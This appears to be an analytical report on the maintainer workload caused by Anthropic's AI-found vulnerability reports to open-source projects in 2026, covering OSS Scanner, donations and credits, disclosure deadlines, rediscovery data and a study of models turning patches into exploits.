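Anthropic sent reports to the kernel, but the public evidence does not show that it caused the flood. Torvalds named no company in the passage that GamingOnLinux quoted, and the rules don't name one either. The known link is Nicholas Carlini, the lead author of Anthropic's February post. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability Hidden for* (2026) reports that by early April Carlini had identified five kernel vulnerabilities with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including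 one that had been in the code for network file sharing since 2003. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini as saying of this kind of flaw, "I have never found one of these in my life before".

Five reports are about what the security list was receiving on a quiet day. Carlini also had hundreds of possible crashes that no one had validated yet. Sending them all at once would have given the list at least a month's worth of reports. Holding them back was considerate, but it left any real flaws among them unfixed for longer. Other people using Claude Code could have sent many more reports, including duplicates, but there is no public count of the tools reporters used.

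### Requests to slow down

Anthropic explained in May that the maintainers who asked it to slow down needed more time to design patches. Several had described themselves as severely short of capacity. The company did not name these maintainers, say how many had asked or explain how it responded.

Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That figure counts calendar days, so it doesn't show how many hours maintainers worked. One maintainer may have left a bug for thirteen days and then fixed it in an hour, while another may have spent every evening on it.

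Anthropic has promised to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The best example is Firefox, where Anthropic and the project talked before the bulk reports began. Some other projects have also asked for unchecked findings in bulk.

But a project can agree to receive reports without agreeing on a pace. After curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, the first message it received from Anthropic was the email with all 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg set the pace himself by entering them on GitHub over several days "to soften the impact" on his colleagues. Anthropic could fairly answer that projects join the service to get findings as soon as possible, but 68 findings in one message are surely "many", and Anthropic could easily have asked how many the team wanted at a time.

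The Ghostscript letter, which reported six high-severity flaws, is harder to judge because there is no public record of an earlier agreement. Six may not count as many, but any one of the flaws could have taken up a volunteer's free time for a week or more.

The programme's totals show no lasting slowdown either. Anthropic sent about seven reports a day between 22 May and 26 August, and about 41 a day from then until 2 November. The number of projects also grew, but the average number of reports per project still rose from 5.7 in May to 7.5 in November. Direct disclosures made up 60% of the increase in reports since May, and many of those went to maintainers who had asked for them. The public ledger omits a project's name until the disclosure window closes, so outsiders can't see how many reports one project received in a given week. There is too little evidence to say whether Anthropic has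 generally kept its promise. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how many projects have agreed on a pace with it.

### An illustration of the hours

A simple calculation shows what the average load could mean for a volunteer. The two assumptions about hours are only illustrative.

By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. Suppose that each takes six hours, which is within Robinson's range, and that the project has one volunteer with five free hours a week:

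7.5 reports × 6 hours = 45 hours

45 hours ÷ 5 hours a week = 9 weeks

The volunteer would finish in nine weeks, or 63 days, which is within a 90-day disclosure window but more than twice as long as a 30-day window. The next table varies the hours per report and adds a batch of 45, the number of suspected vulnerabilities that curl received in November.

| Hours per report | 7.5 reports | 45 reports |
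|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 6 | 9 weeks | 54 weeks |
| 8 | 12 weeks | 72 weeks |

At eight hours per report, the average load takes 84 days, which barely fits within the 90 days. The batch of 45 reports would take longer than 90 days even at two hours each. The curl team reached its verdicts much faster because it has several maintainers, some of them paid, and because most of the findings needed no advisory.

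Anthropic's reports may also be spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If half of the 680 projects had received one report each, the other half would have received about 14 each, and a volunteer on one of those projects would need almost 17 weeks to handle them at six hours per report. Projects also differ widely in how much time they have. A company's paid team might deal with 14 reports in a few days, while a maintainer who is ill or on holiday may not open the first one for a month.

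The 5,087 reports went out over many months. A volunteer can handle seven or eight reports much more easily if they arrive one at a time. If they all arrive on the same day, their deadlines also fall on the same day, and nobody starts on the last flaw for eight weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the volunteer has no other reports. A volunteer who works five hours a week and spends six hours on each report can't quite finish one a week. Robinson estimated that a popular project was already receiving two or three a week before the surge in reports began, so a single volunteer there would have had no time left for Anthropic's.

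## OSS Scanner and the other help offered to maintainers

Anthropic has offered maintainers several kinds of help, including free scans and donated money. Most of it helps them find flaws sooner or diagnose them more easily. Overloaded volunteers lack time, but very little of the help pays for anyone's time.

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, its newest offer to maintainers, on 8 October 2026. It searches a project's code with the company's strongest models and emails the results to the maintainers before anyone has reviewed them. Anthropic had already sent thousands of unreviewed findings to projects that asked for them, and OSS Scanner made this a regular service with an application process. According to KIberblick, it is modelled on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, but uses language models to do the searching.

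### Enrolling, pausing and leaving

To enrol, a core maintainer proposes adding a small file to the scanner's public GitHub repository with the address of the project's code and a contact email. The maintainer also supplies a Dockerfile, a script that installs the project's dependencies and builds the project. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. The scan then runs without internet access.

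Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security. It considers whether strangers can send input to the software, how many other projects depend on it and how often the maintainers update it. Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, and neither do most forks, which are separately developed copies of an existing project. Two days after the launch, KIberblick found nine projects in the repository, including Bitcoin Core, the package manager Homebrew and NSS, the encryption library that Firefox uses.

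Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a way to reproduce it. Where possible, it also includes a proposed patch and a bisection, which is a search through old versions to find the change that introduced the flaw. The bisection could save maintainers the time of doing this search themselves.

Follow-up scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reported that their frequency depends on demand and on how widely people use the project. A project can pause the reports by adding the line `disabled: true` to its file, or leave by deleting its folder. It then receives only the reports that Anthropic sends under its standard process. Neither step affects reports the maintainer has already received.

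### Why no human checks the reports first

Anthropic skips the human check because it can't review candidates as fast as Claude finds them. At the launch, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates from six months of scanning and had reviewed about 6,000. The outside security firms reviewed roughly 140 candidates a week that autumn. At that pace, they would need about three years to review the remaining 23,000, even if Claude found nothing new.

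Maintainers had also asked for the raw findings. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that these requests led Anthropic to create the service, and that its long-term aim is to automate most triage and patching. For now, AI agents cross-check the findings before they go out.

Under OSS Scanner, the maintainer still has to do the human check. According to KIberblick, the agreement that projects accept makes them responsible for examining every report and patch before they change anything. In it, Anthropic warns that reports may describe harmless behaviour as a vulnerability and that patches may break the program. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, noted that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000. Free software usually comes without a warranty, so a low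 cap on a free service is not outrageous, but a volunteer who installs a faulty patch has to deal with the angry users.

The confidentiality term could cause more trouble in practice. KIberblick reports that the findings are Anthropic's confidential material and that maintainers must keep them secret until they fix the flaw. Since late October, curl has wanted low- and medium-severity flaws reported in public, and the Linux kernel's developers treat any bug found with AI as public. A project that applied such a rule to OSS Scanner's findings would seem to break the agreement, unless Anthropic makes exceptions.

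### Who should use it

Anthropic tells maintainers that many projects are already overwhelmed and that the service is for those "already able to keep up with verified high/critical vulnerability reports". This is sensible, because a project with a backlog of confirmed serious flaws gains nothing from unconfirmed and mostly less serious ones, and may take longer to reach the flaws that matter. Yet in the same paragraph Anthropic assures eligible projects that there is "little downside to signing up", which is hard to believe after curl's experience in November.

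KIberblick objects that the service therefore helps the projects that need it least. PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl can keep up, it argues, while a library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time for its findings. That is true, but sending those two people every finding unchecked would be worse.

Small projects could still benefit indirectly, because if large projects check their own findings, the outside firms have more time for everyone else's. But only nine projects were enrolled at the start, and 680 had received reports from Anthropic by early November, so this can't have freed much time yet.

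### What happens to a report nobody answers

Findings from OSS Scanner have no 90-day deadline. Pogorelec explains that if Anthropic later validates a finding through its standard process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers about the validation.

It would be unfair to threaten volunteers with publication over a report that may be wrong. But KIberblick points out that without a deadline, a real flaw can get lost in a batch with nobody asking about it. Users of the software would never know. Anthropic could reduce this risk without setting deadlines by asking each project every few months which reports it has rejected and which it hasn't read. The company would also have fewer findings to validate as a result.

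### The trial

Anthropic tested an early version of the scanner by having penetration testers examine 97 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, drawn from 48 projects. These testers, who attack software with permission to find its weaknesses, also normally check the company's reports. According to Pogorelec, 85 findings met Anthropic's criteria for its standard disclosure process. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

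99% of the findings were real, and 88% were real and worth reporting. The second figure matters more to a maintainer, who has to read a duplicate before recognising it. It is still far higher than the one in six that curl's reporters once achieved.

The trial has limits, most of which KIberblick raised. The reviewers worked on Anthropic's behalf and looked at an early version. More importantly, they looked only at findings with the top two ratings. Those usually get the most careful attention, while much of the tedious work comes from medium and low ones. Every suspected vulnerability in curl's November batch was rated medium or low, so nobody could have predicted from the trial how that batch would turn out.

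Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, said that 72 of the 74 reports his project received were valid and that five became CVEs. The table compares these results with those from the trial and curl's batch.

| Reports | Number | Pointed to a real problem | Met a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, high and critical only | 97 | 96 (99%) | 85 fit for standard disclosure (88%) |
| wolfSSL | 74 | 72 (97%) | 5 became CVEs (7%) |
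| curl, November | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 judged vulnerabilities (11%) |

The figures in the last column are based on different tests, and some of wolfSSL's valid reports may have described vulnerabilities that never got a CVE number. Still, the two projects' results look similar in that Claude was nearly always right that something was wrong with the code, but only a small share of its reports led to a public security entry. KIberblick reports that Anthropic expects more than 90% of the service's findings to be correct. Curl's batch just reaches that mark if ordinary bugs count as correct findings, but falls far short if only vulnerabilities count.

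### What early recipients thought

The people Anthropic quoted at the launch were pleased. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as human-written reports and sometimes better, even when they were raw model output. He said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Mozilla's staff had made a similar point about test cases.

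Stenberg credited the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". This was probably the flaw in HTTP/2 uploads that curl fixed six days after the launch. A month later, he was much less positive about the 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Both opinions are fair, because finding one serious flaw was useful, but dozens of trivial ones take far more work to handle and bring much less benefit.

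Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so they are not a representative sample. It did acknowledge complaints from maintainers that some reports exaggerated the severity of a flaw and that the scanner had misunderstood their project's threat model.

Some projects publish their threat model, and *not a security issue* (2026), a blog post about how projects limit what they accept as a vulnerability, gives examples. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, publishes a list of what it trusts, which includes the operating system and the developer's own code but not data arriving over the network. If a developer's own program can crash Node.js, that may be a bug but isn't a vulnerability. A scanner that hasn't been given this rule could easily report the crash as a vulnerability.

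The maintainers of the web framework Django go further and ask reporters to leave out severity scores and "lengthy background sections". The post's author considers this list a fairly direct description of what a language model writes by default.

Projects enrolled in OSS Scanner can give similar guidance on which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would be useful. Writing this takes a maintainer some hours at the start but could save time on every later report. It doesn't prevent all false positives, though, since curl's documentation already covered the ones Mythos Preview produced in May.

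### Proposed patches

Anthropic's policy is to include a candidate patch in its reports when it has one, and to label where the patch came from. Anthropic also offers to work with the maintainer on a fix that is good enough to release.

A candidate patch can save time, but usually less than expected. For a missing length check, the right fix may be two lines that the maintainer can read and accept in minutes. If the problem comes from the program's design, Claude's patch may stop the crash without fixing the cause, and the maintainer then has to review that patch before writing another. At both Firefox and curl, people often wrote the fix themselves.

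In February, Anthropic's researchers wrote the patches by hand. With OSS Scanner, maintainers get a patch that the model wrote and no person has read, so some of the work shifts from Anthropic to the project.

The offer to collaborate is more useful because it gives maintainers a person who can test the fix, adapt it to older versions and answer questions. Outsiders could judge how useful the offer is if Anthropic published how many fixes its staff had worked on until release.

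### Free access to Claude

Since February, Anthropic has also given some open-source developers six months of free Claude. FOSS Force called it a "stealth launch" because the company seems to have done little more than put up a web page. The free plan was originally Claude Max 20x and is now Claude Ultra. Maintainers can qualify if at least 500 code repositories or 100 packages depend on their work, or if people download it 200,000 times a month. Committers on well-known projects such as the Linux kernel and Django can apply too.

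Claude can save a maintainer time on tests, documentation and the first reading of a report. The time saved depends on the maintainer, who has to learn to use Claude and check its output. The subscription ends after six months, but the reports keep coming, so a maintainer who has come to rely on Claude must then pay for it or stop using it.

The free scanning tools, by contrast, mainly speed up discovery. Anthropic invited maintainers to apply for free, expedited access to Claude Code Security when it launched the tool in February. Maintainers who run such a tool can at least choose when to start and stop, and nobody else's deadline applies to the results, but they still have to triage and fix each finding.

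### Donations, credits and Alpha-Omega

Of the help Anthropic offered, its cash donations are the most likely to add working hours, because they can pay an engineer to triage reports or write fixes. A foundation may also spend the money on audits, tools or administration. Anthropic promised $4 million when it launched Project Glasswing in April. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks*, $2.5 million was for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that funds security work on important open-source software.

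If each of the 5,087 reports sent by 2 November took six hours to handle, and a maintainer's time cost $100 an hour, the work would cost about $3 million. The donations were larger than that, but they did not go to the maintainers who received the reports, and they also have to cover problems unrelated to Anthropic. Paying maintainers wouldn't always get the work done either, since someone with a full-time job may have no spare time for it.

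Anthropic has been far more generous with credits, which recipients can spend only on using Claude. It committed up to $100 million of them to Glasswing. In August it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which has $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists three purposes for the grants, and they would affect maintainers quite differently:

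- Patching known vulnerabilities in widely used projects could save hours, provided that the organisation writes and tests fixes the maintainers are willing to accept.
- Automating scanning and patching speeds up discovery first, and saves hours only if the patches are good.
- Redesigning projects so that whole classes of attack no longer work takes a lot of effort now, but could prevent many future reports.

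The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) raised the main objection, that credits "are not maintainers" and help projects that already have people to use them. The objection holds for a project run by one volunteer. It matters less when an outside organisation has staff but can't afford to run the model, and Anthropic seems to have this kind of recipient in mind. The company is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most projects won't see any effect from the fund for some time.

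Alpha-Omega could help with more than money. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a collaboration with Alpha-Omega to fit AI security tools into the way maintainers already work. A tool that removes duplicates or tests a proposed patch before the maintainer sees it would save hours, but just another scanner would add to the reports waiting for review.

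### Whether Anthropic profits from the problem

Anthropic also sells tools for finding and fixing flaws. It launched Claude Code Security fifteen days after announcing the 500-plus vulnerabilities, and the product page for *Claude Security* cites those vulnerabilities as evidence of what the model can do. Business customers can now use Claude Security to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic bills them for the computing as ordinary usage.

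This gives Anthropic a reason to announce as many findings as possible, whether or not maintainers can handle them. A business that reads about hundreds of hidden flaws in the software it depends on may well buy a scanner. The volunteers who confirm and fix the flaws make the advertisement more convincing without being paid for it. Even the credits bring people to Anthropic's product, and presumably cost the company less than their listed value.

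Anthropic said Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers got models of similar ability. If such models are coming anyway, keeping quiet about the flaws wouldn't protect anyone for long. OSS Scanner is also free for open-source projects, and they can write their own fixes without using Claude.

That is a good defence of looking for the flaws and reporting them, but it doesn't justify leaving so much of the resulting work to volunteers. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI developers must do more, because their models now find flaws faster than anyone can triage them. Anthropic has come close to agreeing. When it launched OSS Scanner as part of its wider Cyber Mission programme, Anthropic (2026) wrote that defenders faced "severe resource shortages that are exacerbated by this moment"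 and that risk had not yet been reduced enough. A company that believes this and earns money from the same models has good reason to fund more of the fixing or assign its own engineers to it.

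## The disclosure deadlines, and whether they were kept

Anthropic announced its disclosure policy on 6 March 2026, a month after announcing the 500 vulnerabilities and more than six weeks after sending the CGIF report. The policy appeared near the end of a post about Firefox by Ben Asher and colleagues. Anthropic wrote that its procedures followed industry norms "for the time being" and might have to change as models improved.

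The first reports therefore went out before Anthropic had published any disclosure rules. In February, Carlini and colleagues doubted that 90-day disclosure windows would last, but gave no deadline of their own. Anthropic may have given each maintainer a deadline privately, as it did in its April letter to the Ghostscript project.

Anthropic's current policy, written after last winter's reports, says that reports made before 1 January 2027 fall under the earlier version and its 90-day deadline. Taken literally, this includes last winter's reports, so anything sent by 5 February was due for publication by 6 May. The Ghostscript, OpenSC, CGIF and Firefox maintainers had fixed their known flaws in the code well before then, but the date matters for the several hundred other flaws.

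### The rules for 2026

Under the 2026 rules, Anthropic aimed to publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it. A maintainer who was making progress as the deadline approached could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was 7 days, and a maintainer working on a fix could ask for another 7. If a maintainer didn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic would try to involve an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, but the deadline stayed the same. Once a patch was available, Anthropic would generally wait 45 days before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to update.

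Anthropic also says only that it "aims" to meet these dates. It may deviate from them for various reasons, and can adjust them if a fix is exceptionally complex. The 90 days are therefore closer to a target than a promise, and Anthropic can publish late without strictly breaking its policy, though some flexibility is sensible for a company that reports to volunteers.

### When a patch comes early

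In June, Garrity pointed out that two sentences in the policy seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but it would also generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A maintainer who fixed a flaw on day 20 couldn't tell whether Anthropic would publish on day 20 or day 65.

Anthropic probably had two stages in mind, a short notice published with the patch and the full analysis 45 days later. The word "full" suggests this, and so does the stated purpose of the wait, which is to keep exploit details from attackers while users update. But Anthropic never described the short notice, and its ledger has no such stage.

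Google's Project Zero avoided this problem in its old rules by giving examples. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. The second example shows that the 30-day wait could run past the original deadline. In Anthropic's version, a patch on day 80 could lead to publication on day 80 or day 125, depending on which sentence one follows.

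In at least one case, Anthropic's practice matched neither sentence. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* covers a serious flaw in OpenSSL and lists a patch on 8 June and publication on 17 August, 70 days later. The real gap may have been longer, because Garrity found that Anthropic updates the ledger in bulk, so its publication dates don't show when readers could first see a finding. The delay hid very little, since the OpenSSL project had explained the flaw in its own advisory on 9 June.

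Both sentences are still in the policy for 2027, with new numbers.

### The rules from January 2027

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced much shorter periods for reports sent from 1 January 2027.

| | Sent in 2026 | Sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for medium and low severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extension on request | 14 days | 14 days |
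| Deadline under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic seeks a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |

Reports that are still open on 1 January keep their old deadlines, so a serious flaw reported on 31 December has a deadline of 31 March, while one reported the next day has a deadline of 31 January.

Anthropic will agree on a longer timetable with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires changing a technical standard that many programs follow.

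Severity now affects the deadline. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. This could happen often, since maintainers have rated far fewer of these flaws high or critical than Claude has. The extra time also gives an overworked maintainer a reason to choose the lower rating.

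The new periods don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said which deadline applies to them. This gap is large because up to 63% of the reports counted in November may have gone out without human review. A maintainer who receives a direct report needs to know whether a person has checked it, and Anthropic could state this and the deadline at the top of each report.

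### One report under both versions

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March. The table shows what happens if it sends the report in 2026 or in 2027.

| What the maintainer does | Consequence | Sent 1 March 2026 | Sent 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reply | Anthropic seeks a coordinator | 31 March | 16 March |
| Doesn't release a patch | Deadline for publication | 30 May | 31 March |
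| Gets an extension, still no patch | Deadline for publication | 13 June | 14 April |
| Releases a patch on day 20 | Full details may appear | 5 May | 20 April |

In the last row, the patch comes out on 21 March in both years. Adding 45 days gives 5 May, and adding 30 gives 20 April. These dates assume Anthropic waits the full period after a patch. If it follows the other sentence, it could publish some details on 21 March.

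The new version reverses an odd incentive. In 2026, a patch on day 20 brings the full details forward, from 30 May to 5 May. In 2027, the same patch delays them, from 31 March to 20 April. More generally, if *p* is the day of the patch, the full details of a serious flaw may appear on these days:

2026: *p* + 45, which is earlier than day 90 if *p* is less than 45

2027: *p* + 30, which is never earlier than day 30

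From January, therefore, the full details of a serious flaw are never published sooner if maintainers patch it than if they don't. Few maintainers would have delayed a fix to postpone publication, but the new arrangement is still better.

The shorter time allowed for a reply is harder on volunteers. Someone who leaves for two weeks on the day a report arrives will have about one day after returning to answer it before Anthropic turns to a coordinator.

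### The overdue reports

On 9 June 2026, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings in the ledger that were already past 90 days. Another 168 would reach that point within a month. Garrity called the next 30 days the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

Anthropic did not update the ledger until 26 August, so it missed those dates. Even with the full 45-day wait, a flaw patched on 9 July, the last day of that month-long period, would have been due by 23 August. Some maintainers may have received extensions, but Anthropic has not published how many it granted.

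Garrity's count is of little use for judging the original 500. At the time, the ledger was supposed to cover only findings by Claude Mythos Preview, and the ten overdue findings would have gone to maintainers by about 11 March. Any unpublished reports of Opus 4.6's findings from January and February would have been overdue earlier and might not have been in the ledger.

On 2 November, Anthropic still wrote on its dashboard that it published details of findings once their disclosure window had closed. Two weeks later, it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were past their deadline but unpublished. It was giving the affected maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports on the dashboard.

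The company did not say how many reports this affected. By 20 August, 90 days had passed for all 455 high or critical findings that still lacked a patch in May. Maintainers have patched some since, and others may have been duplicates, but hundreds could easily still have been overdue in November.

Thirty days from the announcement is 16 December, so in early December nobody could tell whether Anthropic would keep the new date. The announcement also leaves some doubt about whether publication would start then or on 1 January. Any report from the May count that is still unpublished on 16 December will have been private for at least 208 days. Zorz noted that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt.

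The extra 30 days apply only to serious flaws. Two-thirds of the reports in May concerned flaws that Anthropic did not estimate to be of high or critical severity, and it has not announced a publication date for those that are overdue.

Outsiders can't easily count the overdue reports either, because a hidden entry in the ledger doesn't show when Anthropic sent the report, according to the company's description. Willis promised to include the report date and the deadline in Project Zero's trial. Anthropic could add both to its hidden entries without naming the projects.

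Anthropic has been much more lenient than its policy suggests. This probably helped overloaded maintainers, and publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws over the summer could have done real harm. But people who used the affected software received no warning, and maintainers had good reason not to take the deadline seriously. Shortening a deadline that Anthropic doesn't enforce will change little, so the planned publication of the overdue reports matters more.

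### Whether somebody else finds the same flaw

One of Anthropic's two reasons for the shorter deadlines was rediscovery, which means someone else independently finding the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users less if someone else is likely to find it soon.

Better models should make rediscovery more common, as the CyberGym scores Anthropic cited illustrate. Two models from early 2025, each finding under 20% of the benchmark's flaws, could have found entirely different ones. If two of this year's models each find 85%, at least 70% of the flaws must be found by both, because each model misses only 15%. This minimum doesn't apply to real software, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws and two people may never search the same part. Anthropic says it is also seeing more rediscovery in practice, but it gave no figure.

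OpenSSL's advisories offer better evidence because they name who reported each flaw and usually give the dates. OpenSSL (2026) recorded that AISLE reported one flaw, CVE-2026-28386, on 6 January and Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March, 63 days later. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort believed this was the first time the two companies had found the same previously unknown flaw, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

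The next advisory is stronger evidence. On 9 June, OpenSSL (2026) published fixes for 18 flaws, six of which had more than one independent reporter.

| Flaw | Severity | First report | Second report | Days between | Separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-9076 | low | 16 May | 20 May | 4 | 2 |
| CVE-2026-35188 | moderate | 17 March | 26 March | 9 | 3 |
| CVE-2026-42766 | low | 20 April | 4 May | 14 | 4 |
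| CVE-2026-34182 | moderate | 12 March | 17 April, by Anthropic | 36 | 4 |
| CVE-2026-34181 | low | 2 March | 16 April, by Anthropic | 45 | 2 |
| CVE-2026-42767 | low | 27 March | 15 May | 49 | 2 |

Within seven weeks, other people had also found a third of the flaws. The true share may be higher, because people had less reason to report a flaw once the fix was out, and attackers don't report what they find. So for OpenSSL, Anthropic is right that a flaw may not stay private for three months.

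OpenSSL is unusual, though. Many companies search it because so much software depends on it, while a small image library may have only one person looking. Anthropic, or the security firm Calif working with it, reported eight of the 18 OpenSSL flaws. Even with so many searching, nobody else had reported six of those eight by the time OpenSSL released the fixes, 43 to 54 days after the reports. In the wider ledger, Garrity's 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them were about 9% of the 202 fixed at the time. The maintainers may have found some of these themselves.

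Rediscovery is a good reason to fix flaws sooner but a weaker reason to publish them sooner, because publication reveals a flaw to every attacker and a second researcher's discovery doesn't. A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if it leads to earlier patches.

The same concern applies to the time before Anthropic reports a flaw. Anthropic says it discovered the serious OpenSSL flaw patched in June on 28 March, but OpenSSL received the report on 27 April. That delay of 30 days is as long as maintainers will get for a serious flaw from January. Anthropic has confirmed thousands of flaws that it has not yet reported, and its policy sets no deadline for reporting them, although it aims to do so as soon as possible. If rediscovery has become this likely, Anthropic should shorten its own delay as well.

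### Whether maintainers can fix flaws faster

Anthropic's other reason is that models can now help develop fixes. Some evidence supports this. According to Fort, AISLE's system wrote the accepted fixes for 10 of the 20 flaws it found in OpenSSL. AISLE sells this system, but OpenSSL's advisories also credit AISLE's researchers with several fixes. Anthropic's Alex Gaynor helped write two of the fixes in the June release.

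Writing the patch often accounts for little of the time it takes to release a fix. AISLE wrote the fix for the flaw that Anthropic later rediscovered, but OpenSSL didn't release it until 7 April, 91 days after AISLE reported the flaw. The flaw was low-severity, so OpenSSL may have seen no reason to hurry. The two fixes that Gaynor helped with took 53 and 54 days.

OpenSSL's June release fixed eight flaws reported by Anthropic, all within 90 days of the reports. Under the new rules, all eight fixes would have been late. The high-severity flaw took 43 days to fix, over the new limit of 30, and the other seven took 53 or 54 days, over the new limit of 45. With 14-day extensions, all eight would have been on time, the high-severity one by one day. OpenSSL might have released the fixes sooner if it had faced a shorter deadline. But it has paid staff and gets a lot of outside help, so most volunteer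 projects will find these deadlines harder to meet.

Other projects' records for serious flaws vary. The CGIF maintainer took less than a day, while the curl team took 29 days for the HTTP/2 flaw. Ghostscript took 46 days and would have missed the new deadline by two days even with an extension. Thirty days is possible for a capable team that treats a flaw as urgent, but it leaves almost no time for setbacks.

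The start date can also be uncertain. OpenSSL dates the report of the serious June flaw to 27 April, but Anthropic's card gives 28 May. The patch took six weeks by OpenSSL's date and 11 days by Anthropic's. The difference hardly mattered under a 90-day deadline, but under a 30-day deadline the patch would be late by OpenSSL's date and on time by Anthropic's. Anthropic and the maintainer should confirm the start date in writing.

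Volunteers are the least able to speed up. In the earlier illustration, one person with five free hours a week needed nine weeks for an average project's 7.5 reports, at six hours each. To finish in 30 days, that person would have to spend less than three hours on each report. AI could perhaps save that much time on a simple memory flaw with a good patch attached, but it is much less likely to when the maintainer has to redesign something or adapt the fix to several old versions.

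### Slow updates and fast attacks

Once a project releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the advisory or the original report.

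Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and a working exploit for eight. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues then gave it 21 patches for the Windows kernel, without the source code. It turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. In a sample of 25 such vulnerabilities from 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

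The test conditions were favourable. The Firefox attacks worked against the JavaScript engine running without the rest of the browser, and a real attacker must also find victims and avoid detection. Weaker models did far worse. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 produced one.

Still, users cannot update this quickly. The Firefox fixes in the test had been visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. On Windows computers managed through Microsoft's Autopatch service, an update takes about a week to reach 90% of devices, which may not have to restart until day 11. Much other software takes longer, and industrial equipment and medical devices may have to wait for planned maintenance.

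The results support shortening the wait after a patch. If attackers can work from the patch itself, withholding the details for another 45 days protects users less than it used to, though it still offers some protection. Mythos Preview failed to exploit ten of the 18 Firefox flaws, and a full report with instructions for triggering the flaw might have helped it. Such a report would help someone with a weaker model even more. Cutting the wait to 30 days is a reasonable compromise.

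For unpatched flaws, though, Anthropic's own results are a strong argument against publishing after 30 days. Project Zero's old defence of publishing such flaws relied on attacks taking a lot of effort to build. If a model can now build one in hours from a patch alone, it can probably do so at least as easily from a detailed report, and users will have no update to install.

Anthropic could reduce the danger by publishing less at the deadline. To help users protect themselves, it could name the project and the affected feature and explain how to turn that feature off, while holding back the instructions for triggering the flaw. Its policy allows something like this after a patch, but isn't clear about what "details" it will publish when there is no patch.

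### Google's slower schedule

Project Zero also changed its rules in November, three days before Anthropic did. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would now publish every vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero has dropped both the grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. Silvanovich reasoned that attackers can now learn the details from a patch almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team was also finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and no longer had time to negotiate over whether each one was fixed. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using or that are already public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks.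 In rare cases it has made other exceptions, such as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

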